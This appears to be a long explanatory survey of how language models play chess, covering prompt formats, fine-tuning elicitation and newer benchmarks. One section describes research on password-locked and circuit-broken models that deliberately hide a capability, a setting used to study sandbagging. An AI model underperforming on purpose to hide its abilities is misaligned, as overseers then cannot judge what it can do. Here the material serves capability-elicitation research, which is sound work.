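Carlini remarked that the ratings in his header did not matter much, but he said he had not run a proper comparison. Acher compared two headers, and the model's rating was almost the same with both. Illegal outputs ended 19 of the 99 games with the altered header (19%) and 51 of the other 340 (15%). He concluded that no particular header was magic, though he thought it useful to include one. More direct instructions, beginning with words like "You play a chess game", had worked less well in his early trials.

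Both of Acher's headers described strong players, so a proper test of the ratings' effect would still need to use the same moves with ratings of 1,200 in the header.

*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post from a research training program's winter 2023–24 cohort, has a related result for the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. Deleting a request to play at a 2,000 level made very little difference to the model's moves, but the model was markedly better at predicting the best move in games between players rated 1,800 or more than in games between players rated below 1,400. So the moves of a game may affect the prediction more than a stated rating does. However, the two groups of players reach different positions, and the best move may be easier to find in some of them.

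The formula gives a reason to expect this, because the header is only one piece of evidence about the players and every move adds another. By move 30, the moves should outweigh almost anything in the header. The header should matter most in the opening, where a model can play well from memory anyway.

The result line is another possible influence. Players make better moves, on average, in games they win, so a line recording a win for the model's side should in principle help. In the post's tests of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the line always recorded such a win, so the size of the effect is unknown.

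### Where the chess knowledge came from

A header or a record can only draw on chess that the model learned in training. OpenAI described some of GPT-4's training data in the appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper about training strong models with the help of weaker ones. The data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, included chess games in PGN, but only those by players rated 1,800 or higher.

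The paper used chess puzzles as one of its tasks. To match the pretraining format, the researchers wrote each puzzle as the list of moves leading up to it. A typical prompt begins "1. d4 1... Nf6 2. Nf3 2... d5" and stops just before the solution. The OpenAI researchers, who knew what was in the training data, chose the same kind of prompt that outside users had found by trial and error.

Their models could solve puzzles in this format before any training on puzzles, and larger models did better. Some large models got worse when the researchers fine-tuned them on answers from much weaker models. This fits the prediction account, since a model trained to predict a weak player's answers should start to give weak answers. However, wrong answers would be poor training material under any explanation.

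Filtered data would also explain why the header mattered so little. If nearly every PGN record in the training data came from a player above 1,800, then the format alone makes a strong player likely, and a high rating in the header adds almost no information.

All of this is about GPT-4. OpenAI has never confirmed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from similar data. Karvonen, commenting as karvonenadam, called this a guess based on how well the model played. The guess is plausible because OpenAI made both models and could easily have reused the games. But OpenAI's text-davinci-003 could barely get through an opening, so not every OpenAI model of the period had the same ability.

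Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, used the appendix to explain why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess at that time. rauno reports a related observation by dynomight that base and chat models from other families differed much less than OpenAI's did. If the other companies' models had learned little chess, a better format would not have improved their play much.

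The quality of the games seems to affect how well a model plays. Karvonen also trained a small model entirely on Stockfish's games, and it played 100 to 200 Elo points better in his tests. He cautioned that testing against Stockfish favored a model trained on Stockfish's games, and that he had included some games against random moves to make that model more robust.

The 1,800 cutoff's closeness to the model's rating of about 1,750 probably means little. The cutoff is a minimum, so the average player in the data must have been stronger, and the appendix does not specify the rating system. A model can also predict that a strong player is to move and still fail to find the strong move.

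The filter also makes Carlini's test harder to interpret. Karvonen's models were trained on games by players across a wide range of ratings, which gave them many examples of weak play to imitate. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained mostly on games by good players, an absurd game would be unlike almost anything in its training data, and the model would be more likely to lose track of the board. But its training data presumably also included plenty of amateur chess from web pages, so its split may differ in either direction from the even one Karvonen found.

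### Spaces and castling

Some format effects come from how the tokenizer splits the text rather than from who is playing. In models like gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a space usually belongs to the token after it, so in `2. Nf3` the knight's move begins with a token that includes the space.

A prompt that ends with "2." lets the model continue as it would have in training. If the prompt ends with an extra space, the next token has to begin without one, and text is rarely split that way in the training data. The moves are identical and a person would hardly notice the extra space, but when dynomight tested open models, they played "much, much worse" with it.

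Carlini left out the final space for this reason, so his bot extended an opponent's "O-O" with "-O". He hadn't realized that one legal move could be the beginning of another, in which case a prompt without the space doesn't show that the opponent's move is finished.

Limits on reply length can have similar effects. Acher allowed five or six tokens per move, which may have cut off some pawn promotions, although raising the limit did not help much.

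### Was there a hidden chess engine?

Some people suspected that the model was not choosing the moves itself. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, a discussion that crescit_eundo started on Hacker News, one commenter suggested that OpenAI had seen chess as a benchmark worth winning, built a special case for it into gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and left it out of later models because the press had lost interest. Another commenter suspected that the model had learned to recognize a chess game and pass it to an engine.

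The suspicion has some basis, because one model played far better than related models, including newer ones, and OpenAI did not publish how it worked. A third commenter pointed to a code change that added chess evaluations, but this shows only that someone wanted to measure how well models play.

The games are strong evidence that the model was not using a chess engine. An engine returns legal moves, even when set to play badly. The illegal outputs Acher collected include a queen moving through another piece, a capture of the model's own pawn, and the beginnings of several PGN comments. One comment begins with the name of a grandmaster, Leko, and another begins to give the time left on a player's clock. Such comments appear in published game records, but an engine would not normally produce them.

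Carlini's tests support the same conclusion. The model solved half as many puzzles when the pieces had reached their squares by a silly route. That would not happen to a chess engine, which chooses its move from the position and a few facts about the past, such as castling rights and repetitions. The model also answered the Bongcloud with the Double Bongcloud and continued the opponent's castling move with an extra "-O", which a strong engine would not do.

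The supposed motive for cheating is weak too. A company that had cheated to win a benchmark would presumably have announced the win, but users discovered the model's chess ability on their own, in a release meant mainly to replace older completion models. Ordinary training on game records was also enough to produce legal and fairly strong play in Karvonen's small models, which run on a home computer's graphics card, so an engine isn't necessary.

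derefr proposed a version that is harder to rule out. On this view, the model hands the game to a second language model with special training in chess, or switches on a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters for one kind of task. A chess-trained language model would also copy joke openings and begin comments, so none of the games can exclude it. There is no positive evidence for it either, and the filtered games in GPT-4's pretraining suggest a simpler way for OpenAI to have given a model this skill. If derefr were right, the chess would still come from learned prediction, but the game record would be selecting a different set of parameters instead of bringing out an ability that was in the main model all along.

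## Did chat training remove the skill or hide it, and can fine-tuning bring it back?

OpenAI's chat models played much worse chess than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Chat training may have changed the parameters so much that the skill was gone whatever the prompt, in which case only new chess training could restore it. Or the skill may have survived in the parameters without showing up in ordinary conversation, and a better prompt format or a little fine-tuning should then be enough to bring it back. Part of the skill could also have been lost and part hidden.

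### Dynomight's two posts

In November 2024, dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, the comparison in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct left 12 other models far behind against Stockfish's lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), the models included a small Llama model and GPT-3.5, and each got the same query. A forum discussion, *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, lists the four explanations that dynomight proposed:

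- Large enough base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on more chess games.
- Some model architectures suit chess better than others.
- Different types of training data "compete", which presumably means that chess has to make up a large enough share of the data before a model learns it well.

The best player, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, is itself instruction-tuned, which is evidence against the idea that instruction tuning destroys the ability. Any damage would have to come from something more specific to chat training. Extra chess data in OpenAI's training set could explain why other companies' models did badly, and one person in the discussion guessed that chess makes up 1–4% of the documents in it. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI's own newer chat models also did badly, unless the company had stopped using the games.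 Outsiders can hardly test the ideas about architecture and competing data, because OpenAI publishes neither its designs nor its data.

Another commenter objected that Dynomight had given the base models instructions instead of a text to continue, so the format could also explain their low scores. The commenter suggested repeating the test with a plain completion task, which might show how much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of chat training that rewards replies people prefer. Someone else recalled a claim on Twitter that chat models can still play well, that their input and output format keeps them from using the ability, and that a little fine-tuning brings it back.

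A week later, dynomight reached a similar view. As Willison summarizes the follow-up post, a completion model naturally produces good next moves, but something about turning the task into a chat makes the moves much worse. After trying many prompts, dynomight got GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two changes that helped most were adding three examples to the prompt, each pairing an input with a valid move, and having the model repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own.

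With the repetition, if the user's message contains `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`, the model doesn't reply with just `Nc6`. It replies:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6`

Three examples are too few to teach chess, and the repeated moves contain only information already in the prompt, so most of the skill must already have been in GPT-4o's parameters. Chat training therefore didn't remove the skill completely from this model, though it may have removed part of it. GPT-4o nearly matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but that is an older and different model, and GPT-4o's own base model might have played better. Testing this would require giving that base model a game record, and OpenAI has never released the model.

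There are also two possible reasons why repeating the game helps. Willison describes it as a way for the model to reconstruct the state of the game, and processing the moves a second time may produce a more accurate picture of the board. But the repetition also puts a game record directly before the new move, inside the model's own reply, which again makes the task look like continuing a document. A tester could separate the two explanations by having the model repeat the game, write an ordinary sentence, and then give its move. If repeating the game still helped, the second pass over the moves would be the more likely cause.

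### One block of moves or one move per turn

Dynomight also tried some fine-tuning, which Willison found less convincing than the prompting results. A more systematic attempt had come in June 2024 from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, originally titled *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, tested whether fine-tuning makes up for a bad prompt format.

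The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which users could reach only through chat. The researchers took recorded games, stopped each at a random point from turn 3 onward and asked the model for the next move at temperature 1. They counted illegal moves. For legal moves, they measured "regret", which is how much worse the model's position became than if Stockfish 16 had chosen the move.

They compared two families of prompts. In one, they told the model in a system message that it was a chess tutor and put the whole game so far in a single user message, such as `1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4`. In the other, each move was a separate message, with one player's moves in the user's messages and the other's in the assistant's. Some versions of the second format numbered White's moves, and one replaced SAN with plain English, such as "pawn to e4".

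Even among prompts that included the whole game, small changes in wording could have large and sometimes strange effects. Telling the model that it was playing White changed the overall results little, although this was false in half of the positions. Telling it that it was playing Black changed them greatly. As expected, each statement made the model relatively more accurate when playing the color it named. Adding "Output your move in algebraic notation without commentary" after the game helped a lot, although the system message already asked for a move without commentary.

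Adding sample outputs to the system message hurt performance just as dramatically, while dynomight's three examples later helped GPT-4o. Dynomight's examples showed complete inputs with the right kind of answer, whereas the MATS prompt only listed "Bb3", "O-O" and "aRxd3#" as sample outputs, with no positions attached. The last of these is also incorrect SAN, which would write the move as "Raxd3#". The researchers did not say whether the faulty example caused the harm, but it's an obvious possibility.

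Excluding prompts that often failed to produce a chess move, the best prompt led to illegal moves in about 5% of positions and the worst in a little over 25%. The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with only one prompt, a PGN record with headers for a world championship game. The model's error rate was about 0.1% as White and 0.25% as Black.

These differences matter more over a full game. If a player has to make 40 moves and the chance of an illegal one is the same each time, the probability of getting through without any is

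(1 − error rate)^40

If each move has a 0.25% chance of being illegal, a model has about a 90% chance of making 40 moves without an illegal one. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is about 13%, and at 25% it is roughly 1 in 100,000. Real errors are not spread so evenly, but the calculation shows how a chat model can usually make legal moves and still fail to finish most of its games.

With the best prompts, the average regret of the chat model's legal moves was so close to that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that the researchers could not confidently tell the two apart. If chat training had removed the model's chess skill, its legal moves should have become much worse as well. This is some evidence that the training hid the skill rather than removing it, but the measure favors models that make many illegal moves. A position where the model fails to find a legal move drops out of the average, and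 such positions are probably harder than most. The researchers also noticed that most versions made more illegal moves as Black, which lowered their average regret as Black.

### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo separately on each prompt format, using best-of-N. In this method, the model usually produces several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and the model trains on it.

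They describe a common expectation that models fine-tuned on different formats should all rise to about the same level and stay there. If a model can already play chess and a bad format only fails to trigger that ability, fine-tuning should fix the problem quickly, because this is a small change compared with learning to play. Any further improvement would require real chess training, which is much slower.

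That happened only within the whole-game family. Its prompts had given very different results before fine-tuning, which removed most of those differences. The five models fine-tuned on whole-game prompts also tended to choose the same moves, as they would if they were all using the same skill.

Even after fine-tuning, the models that saw one move per turn did worse than the models that saw the whole game. Their illegal-move rates formed two separate clusters, one for each family, and regret showed the same split less clearly. The original model, given whole-game prompts and no fine-tuning, chose the same moves as the fine-tuned whole-game models more often than the fine-tuned one-move-per-turn models did. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning on separate moves had not activated the same way of playing.

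None of the fine-tuned models played legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The researchers thought that either the chat format or chat training must be causing lasting damage, but their experiment couldn't separate the two. Every prompt to gpt-3.5-turbo, including the whole-game prompts, passed through the chat template, so nobody could test the same parameters on a bare game record. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed whether gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct started from the same base model.

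The persistent gap between the two families is more surprising, because both used the same chat model. A person who can follow a game on a score sheet can also follow it in a series of messages. The researchers point out that almost the only thing the model has to do differently is skip a couple of lines after each move, yet fine-tuning didn't teach it to do this well enough to close the gap.

### Was the fine-tuning strong enough?

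One commenter, Fabien Roger, wasn't surprised that gpt-3.5-turbo needed more training to handle an unfamiliar format, but he would have been surprised if it needed a huge amount. He wanted to know exactly how much it needed. If the one-move-per-turn models would have caught up after a few thousand more examples, the experiment shows only that the researchers stopped training early.

He also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service was too weak. The company probably trained a very small LoRA adapter rather than adjusting all of the model's parameters, and such an adapter may be able to change the style of an answer without repairing how the model follows a game. Outside researchers couldn't check this because OpenAI ran the training on its own machines.

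His other objection was that the original title generalized from one model and one game. GPT-3.5 was probably trained on an enormous number of games in one notation, which might make it unusually bad at any other format. He compared this to GPT-4 being less capable when writing in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. He suggested a title limited to GPT-3.5's chess abilities, which the post now uses.

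A second commenter agreed about the title and added that small changes in a fine-tuning setup can greatly affect the result for any task. On this view, the experiment may have had more to do with the ordinary difficulty of fine-tuning a model well than with formats. The commenter still thought serious fine-tuning might bring out abilities more efficiently than an equally serious search for prompts.

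These objections mainly weaken the claim that fine-tuning *cannot* bridge the two formats. They do less to explain why the same kind of training worked within one family of prompts but not across both. Even with a weak adapter and a small data set, training removed most of the differences between whole-game prompts. The one-move-per-turn format must therefore be a harder obstacle than a badly worded instruction, even if longer training would overcome it.

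A skill can therefore be hidden to different degrees. The wording of a system message probably affects what kind of answer the model tries to give, and a small adjustment fixes that. Splitting the game into messages may affect an earlier step, in which the model works out where the pieces are. If so, the knowledge of good moves is still there, but the model applies it to a faulty picture of the board. That would also fit the finding that illegal moves are common while the legal moves are of similar quality. Nobody has looked inside gpt-3.5-turbo to check.

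### When there is little skill to bring out

Fine-tuning can restore a hidden skill only if the model has that skill. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) encountered this limit in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, when they trained three small open models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries different answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The models practiced on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles and made eight attempts at each. The prompt gave the position as a FEN, listed every legal move and asked the model to reason before answering.

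In one version of the experiment, a move earned a point only if it was the puzzle's solution. In another, a separate chess network estimated the chance of winning after the move, so a decent but imperfect move still earned partial credit. The all-or-nothing reward failed completely for two of the three models, which is unsurprising because a model that almost never finds the solution gets almost no signal to learn from. The graded reward worked better, but all the models leveled off at about 25–30% on a test of 10,000 other puzzles, where they had to get the entire sequence of moves right. For comparison, the paper cites 66.5% for chess models rated at 1,800 Elo.

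Hwang and colleagues found that training with SAN led to real progress, while the same training with UCI notation gave substantially worse results for both models they compared. They suspect that the models had seen far more chess in SAN than in UCI notation before this training. That would parallel the MATS result, since further training would work better with a familiar format than with an unfamiliar one.

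However, the SAN prompts also gave more help because, unlike UCI notation, SAN marks captures, checks and checkmates in the list of legal moves. In one sample prompt, White can checkmate immediately with "Qg7#". The trained Qwen model chose this move but described it in its reasoning as "direct but risky", although checkmate carries no risk. Some of SAN's advantage may therefore come from these hints rather than from familiarity. Testing SAN with the marks removed would show how much.

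The models learned nothing useful without the list of legal moves, but it hardly mattered whether the prompt gave the position as a FEN, a PGN game record or both. The game record was decisive for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so these models probably had no comparable skill for a record to bring out. The comparison isn't exact, because Hwang and colleagues placed the record inside long instructions and asked for reasoning before the move. They did not test how the base models continue a game record on its own.

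They also gave the untrained models two tests of basic chess knowledge. In the first, the models had to give the FEN of the position reached by playing one to five legal moves from a given FEN. All six models, three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, scored 0%. In the second, they had to choose the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned versions scored between 52.0% and 53.7%, barely above chance, and the base models scored lower, probably because their answers often weren't in the required form.

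A score of 0% on the first test is not conclusive, because a single wrong character in the FEN counts as a failure. A model could track the pieces correctly and still miscount the empty squares. But the models also misread positions in their written reasoning. In one example, White has a king, a queen and three pawns, and can take an undefended rook with the queen. The trained Qwen2.5-7B model described "two queens and the rook on the first rank" and then used the queen to capture a pawn, leaving the queen open to capture.

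Better examples of reasoning didn't help either. Hwang and colleagues trained two of the models on 1,000 solutions written by OpenAI's o3, a model built to reason at length, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models wrote fuller explanations but leveled off at similar scores, and Llama's went down. The researchers concluded that the models lacked chess knowledge from pretraining and that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what is already there.

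Much larger amounts of chess training can add the missing knowledge. Hwang and colleagues cite ChessLLM, which reached a rating of 1,788 after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of complete games. That is close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating, but after so much training, the rating doesn't show what the model could do beforehand. Successful fine-tuning is evidence of a hidden skill only if the training was too small to teach the skill from scratch.

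### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

People outside OpenAI don't know how well gpt-3.5-turbo could play chess at its best, so they can't tell how much skill the MATS researchers failed to recover. Other researchers avoided this problem by hiding a skill in a model themselves.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt included a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, and compared each method's score with the score the model got when given the password.

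Fine-tuning on a few high-quality solutions was often enough to recover the whole skill. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even those with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked even when the researchers had no solutions and could only grade the model's attempts. They warned that fine-tuning may be less reliable without good solutions, for example if a model's hidden ability exceeds what people can demonstrate.

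This makes simple hiding look like a poor explanation of the MATS result. If the one-move-per-turn format worked like a missing password, a modest amount of fine-tuning should have removed the gap. But the difference in training methods could matter. The MATS researchers used best-of-N, which normally depends on the model's own attempts, while the quickest recoveries from a password lock used high-quality solutions. The second commenter on the MATS post also cited Roger's password experiments as evidence that fine-tuning can go wrong for many reasons, including an unlucky random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training).

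A password lock is also an artificial way to hide a skill. The researchers add it in a short round of training, and the model only has to learn when to perform poorly. Chat training is much more extensive and wasn't designed to hide chess skill. It may have left the skill intact, damaged parts of it or changed how the model processes a game.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the skill harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some with a method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing instead of only training it to give worse answers. They then compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering as ways to recover the skill. Steering changes the activations directly, much as Karvonen did to raise his chess model's skill.

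On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning could recover it from the circuit-broken models. So a skill can still be present when a thorough search for prompts has failed, and how hard it is to recover can depend on the task, even when the skill was hidden in the same way. It isn't obvious which task chess resembles more, because chess moves are as short as multiple-choice answers but a game record doesn't list the options.

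Both studies weaken the case that chat training removed the chess skill if the only evidence is bad play in conversation, since their locked models also performed badly until someone found the right method. They are less useful for explaining the remaining gap in legal moves, because nobody knows whether gpt-3.5-turbo ever came close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's reliability.

The finding that unlocking one skill can unlock others suggests an inexpensive experiment. A researcher could fine-tune a chat model on whole games and then test it with one move per turn. If chat training had suppressed chess skill in every format, the improvement should carry over. If the one-move format disrupts the model's ability to track the board, most of the improvement should be limited to whole games. The MATS researchers planned to study which format changes matter after fine-tuning, but they did not report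 this test.

### How to tell removal from hiding

A direct test needs full access to a base model that plays chess well and a chat model made from it. The researcher would give both models the same game records without a chat template and compare their moves, then put the records inside the template and test the chat model again.

If the chat model plays as well as the base model on bare records but badly in conversation, the chat format is hiding the skill. If it also plays badly on bare records, chat training has changed something in the parameters, but the skill could still be hidden more deeply, as in the circuit-broken models, rather than removed. To test this, the researcher could fine-tune the chat model and a similar model that never learned chess on the same small number of games. Both would learn something, so the useful measure is how much faster the chat model improves.

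Probes for the board position, like the ones Karvonen used, would help locate the problem. The three tests would be expected to come out as follows:

| Test | If chat training removed the skill | If the skill is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bare game records, no chat template | Chat model plays much worse than the base model | Chat model plays about as well, unless the skill is deeply hidden |
| A little fine-tuning on chess | Chat model learns about as slowly as a model that never knew chess | Chat model recovers much faster |
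| Probes for the board position | Board is hard to recover in any format | Board is easy to recover in at least one format |

The results could be mixed. A chat model might still represent the board accurately but judge moves less well, in which case the probes would suggest that the skill was hidden and the weaker play would suggest that it was removed. Fine-tuning could also restore the skill quickly if chat training damaged it but left enough to make relearning easy. The difference between damage and hiding would then matter little in practice.

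This test can't be run on OpenAI's models from the GPT-3.5 period because the company never released their parameters, and the open models that Hwang and colleagues used seem to have too little chess skill for chat training to remove. In his comments on the MATS post, Roger suggested training a new model from scratch on half chess and half web text, mainly as a way to try fine-tuning all of a model's parameters. Adding a round of chat training would also let researchers test the same model before and after, and they would know exactly which games were in its training data.

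## Do newer models still depend on how a chess position is written?

Most of the models researchers tested on chess in 2025 and 2026 are chat models, and many are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. A reasoning model could in principle get around an awkward prompt format by first rewriting the position in one it handles well. Letting models reason helps a great deal in these tests, but some models still play much worse when only the format changes.

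### Losing to random moves

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had more than 50 models play Black against a program that picks its moves at random. Before each move, the model received a short instruction and a choice of three commands. It could view the board as a diagram of chess symbols, list the legal moves, or make a move, which had to be in UCI notation. The model didn't see the game's earlier moves. It lost if it gave three invalid answers at one step or took ten steps without making a move. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

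On average, reasoning models won 45.4% of their games and other models 0.7%. GPT-4o was among the weak models, even though it had played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with dynomight's best prompt. In LLM CHESS, its November 2024 version played 71 games against random moves and won 3, lost 6 and drew the other 62, all at the move limit. Dynomight may have used another version, but it's unlikely that one version was a decent club player and another rarely beat random moves. The format is the more likely cause, although it differed in several ways (the notation, the missing record, the commands) and the two results aren't enough to tell which one weakened its play.

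Another 35 models scored zero because they never completed a game. They include four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose games all ended because of too many invalid answers. With the best whole-game prompts in the MATS experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo made illegal moves in only about 5% of positions, so a zero in this benchmark is poor evidence of how well a model plays chess. About 62% of the errors across the benchmark were replies in which the software couldn't find a valid command, and the rest were illegal moves.

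In a side experiment, Kolasani and colleagues separated chess skill from the ability to follow the answer format. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished only 62.4% of its games on its own and scored 32.3%, counting draws as half a win. The researchers then passed its answers, along with two from the non-reasoning GPT-4.1-mini, to another GPT-4.1 model that wrote the final answer. This group finished every game and scored 62.9%. The same setup raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. Groups of only non-reasoning models won no games, so the extra wins most likely came from the reasoning models' own chess skill once another model handled the format.

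### Notation, information and reasoning

Chess tests often change several things at once. A prompt with a FEN may also list the legal moves, and a test of a new notation may use a model that reasons for longer. Kolasani and colleagues made enough separate comparisons to estimate the size of each effect. They tested two small reasoning models, Grok 3 Mini from xAI and o4-mini from OpenAI. The table gives the models' scores against an opponent that plays random moves. Both models used low reasoning effort except in the last row.

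| What changed | Comparison | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | Diagram in chess symbols → diagram in letters | 61.7% → 63.3% | 73.3% → 88.3% |
| Notation | Diagram in chess symbols → FEN | 61.7% → 63.3% | 73.3% → 95.0% |
| Information | FEN with legal moves on request → FEN alone | 63.3% → 36.7% | 95.0% → 86.7% |
| Information | No earlier moves → all earlier moves | 61.7% → 75.0% | 73.3% → 76.7% |
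| Delivery | Board and legal moves on request → both in the prompt | 61.7% → 71.7% | 73.3% → 96.7% |
| Reasoning | Low effort → high effort | 58.7% → 86.4% | 70.9% → 96.1% |

Each score in the first five rows comes from 30 games, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 10 points. Scores in the last row come from 38 to 74 games each, which is why its starting figures differ slightly.

Notation made no real difference to Grok 3 Mini, but it changed o4-mini's results by 15 to 22 points. The change from symbols to letters is the table's purest test of notation because both diagrams contain the same information. A FEN also gives castling rights and any en passant square, so some of its advantage could come from this extra information, although these details rarely decide a game against an opponent that moves at random.

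Removing the list of legal moves showed the opposite pattern. Grok 3 Mini lost about 27 points, while o4-mini lost about 8, which could be chance. The paper's main text reports that o4-mini *improved* by 10 points without the list, but it compares that result with the standard setting, which used a diagram instead of a FEN. Because o4-mini did much better with a FEN, the change in notation can explain the reported improvement. An appendix makes the correct comparison, using a FEN both with and without the list.

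More reasoning raised both models' scores by 25 to 28 points, and no other change in the table had a large effect on both. The full effect of reasoning may be larger, since these models do some reasoning even at low effort.

The "delivery" row is also about format. The model could get the same board and list in both settings, but in one it had to ask for them. o4-mini scored 23 points lower when it had to ask, a drop as large as the one from the worst choice of notation. It may sometimes have moved without looking at the list first.

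o4-mini already scored close to 100% in several settings, which left little room for improvement. The scores also mostly measure whether a model can beat a helpless opponent within 100 moves. Giving o4-mini a list of the earlier moves barely raised its score, but its rate of blunders (moves that cut its estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points) fell from 11.2% to 1.6%. Against a stronger opponent, that drop could have changed whether it won or lost.

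### Rebuilding the board from a conversation

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a "Blindfold" mode to test how well models keep track of the pieces. In this mode, the model sees the game only as a conversation containing both players' moves. In the other three modes, it gets the position as a FEN. "Bullet" forbids reasoning before the move, "Blitz" allows it, and "Standard" is for reasoning models, which always reason first.

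They gave models the same 1,000 positions in the different modes and recorded how often the move was legal and how often it was among Stockfish's top three. The conversations averaged 47 turns. These are the results without a list of legal moves:

| Model | Legal moves: FEN → conversation | Top-three moves: FEN → conversation |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 98.0% → 86.9% | 62.0% → 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 85.5% → 68.7% | 40.5% → 21.5% |
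| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking (reasoning) | 90.7% → 43.6% | 36.0% → 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 82.5% → 44.6% | 23.7% → 10.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% → 72.7% | 29.3% → 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% → 77.3% | 18.2% → 18.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% → 75.3% | 17.0% → 17.2% |

All four reasoning models did much worse with the conversation. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to rebuild the board in writing but struggled, especially after more than 90 turns. So these models still depended on the format. Reasoning gave them a way to cope, but it became less reliable as the game went on.

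The three non-reasoning models made at least as many legal moves from the conversation as from the FEN. Liu and colleagues think GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B were lazy, because their answers mostly continued from the last move without any sign of rebuilding the board. But a guess based only on the last move would probably not be legal three times out of four in the middle of a game. The models may have tracked the position internally while continuing the list of moves, much as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did, though far less well. GPT-4.1's moves were still worse than with a FEN, though they were legal just as often.

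A list of legal moves made up for much of the loss. When a conversation replaced the FEN, Doubao's rate of top-three moves fell by 23 points without the list but by only 7 with it. But the list did not always lead to better moves. When GPT-4.1 was given a FEN, adding the list raised its rate of legal moves from 71.6% to 97.5%, while its rate of top-three moves fell from 29.3% to 25.9%.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that models play much worse when they aren't allowed to reason, but their figures for non-reasoning models are mixed. Without the list, GPT-4.1 found a top-three move in 28.7% of positions when it had to answer immediately and 29.3% when it could reason first. For Qwen3-235B with the list, the figures were 17.8% and 24.9%. A few sentences of ordinary reasoning seem to help much less than the long reasoning that o3 and similar models learn in training.

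Blindfold mode presents one move per message, the format that gave gpt-3.5-turbo so much trouble in the MATS experiments, so it doesn't show how newer models handle a whole game in one block. PGN2FEN, a 2025 benchmark by Aidan Cooper, comes closer to testing this. It gives a model a game record in SAN and asks for the FEN of the final position. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) describes it as exposing failures to reconstruct the board over long games. *ChessQA*'s own benchmark of 3,500 chess questions includes a similar task, which gives the model a FEN and 1 to 15 further moves and asks for the new FEN. Both tests require an exact FEN, so they also measure whether a model can write out the position, which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct never had to do to play well.

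### SAN or UCI for the answer

Wen and colleagues use UCI notation for moves because each move then has exactly one spelling. In SAN, the spelling can depend on the position, since a move may need an extra letter to show which of two knights is moving. Wen and colleagues argue that the test is fair because models have almost certainly seen all the standard notations in training.

A model can have seen two notations and still be better at one. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (July 2026) report that o3 and gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, made fewer illegal moves in PGN-style notation than in UCI. The prompts gave the position as a FEN in both cases. They attribute the difference to chess writing in the training data, which more often uses algebraic notation. This would fit the results of Hwang and colleagues, whose small models learned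 more from training in SAN than in UCI.

However, the finding appears in a remark about prompts in an appendix, without any figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect could also arise because UCI requires the starting square, so a model that slightly misplaces a knight may still give a legal move in SAN but not in UCI. Asking for SAN moves that always include the starting square, such as "Ng1f3", would help separate the effect of this requirement from that of familiarity.

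In the same paper, the content of a prompt mattered far more than its form. Cui and colleagues had the two models play 100 Lichess puzzles and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning from the final position. Perfect play would average 0.877. On its own, o3 averaged 0.622. It reached 0.851 when the prompt included the engine's best moves as structured data, and 0.813 when o3 had first rewritten those moves as prose. For gpt-oss-120b, the three scores were 0.195, 0.602 and 0.580. Adding the moves as structured data raised the two models' averages by 0.23 and 0.41, while rewriting them as prose lowered the averages by less than 0.04, about as much as the scores varied between runs.

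### Has a newer model overtaken gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct?

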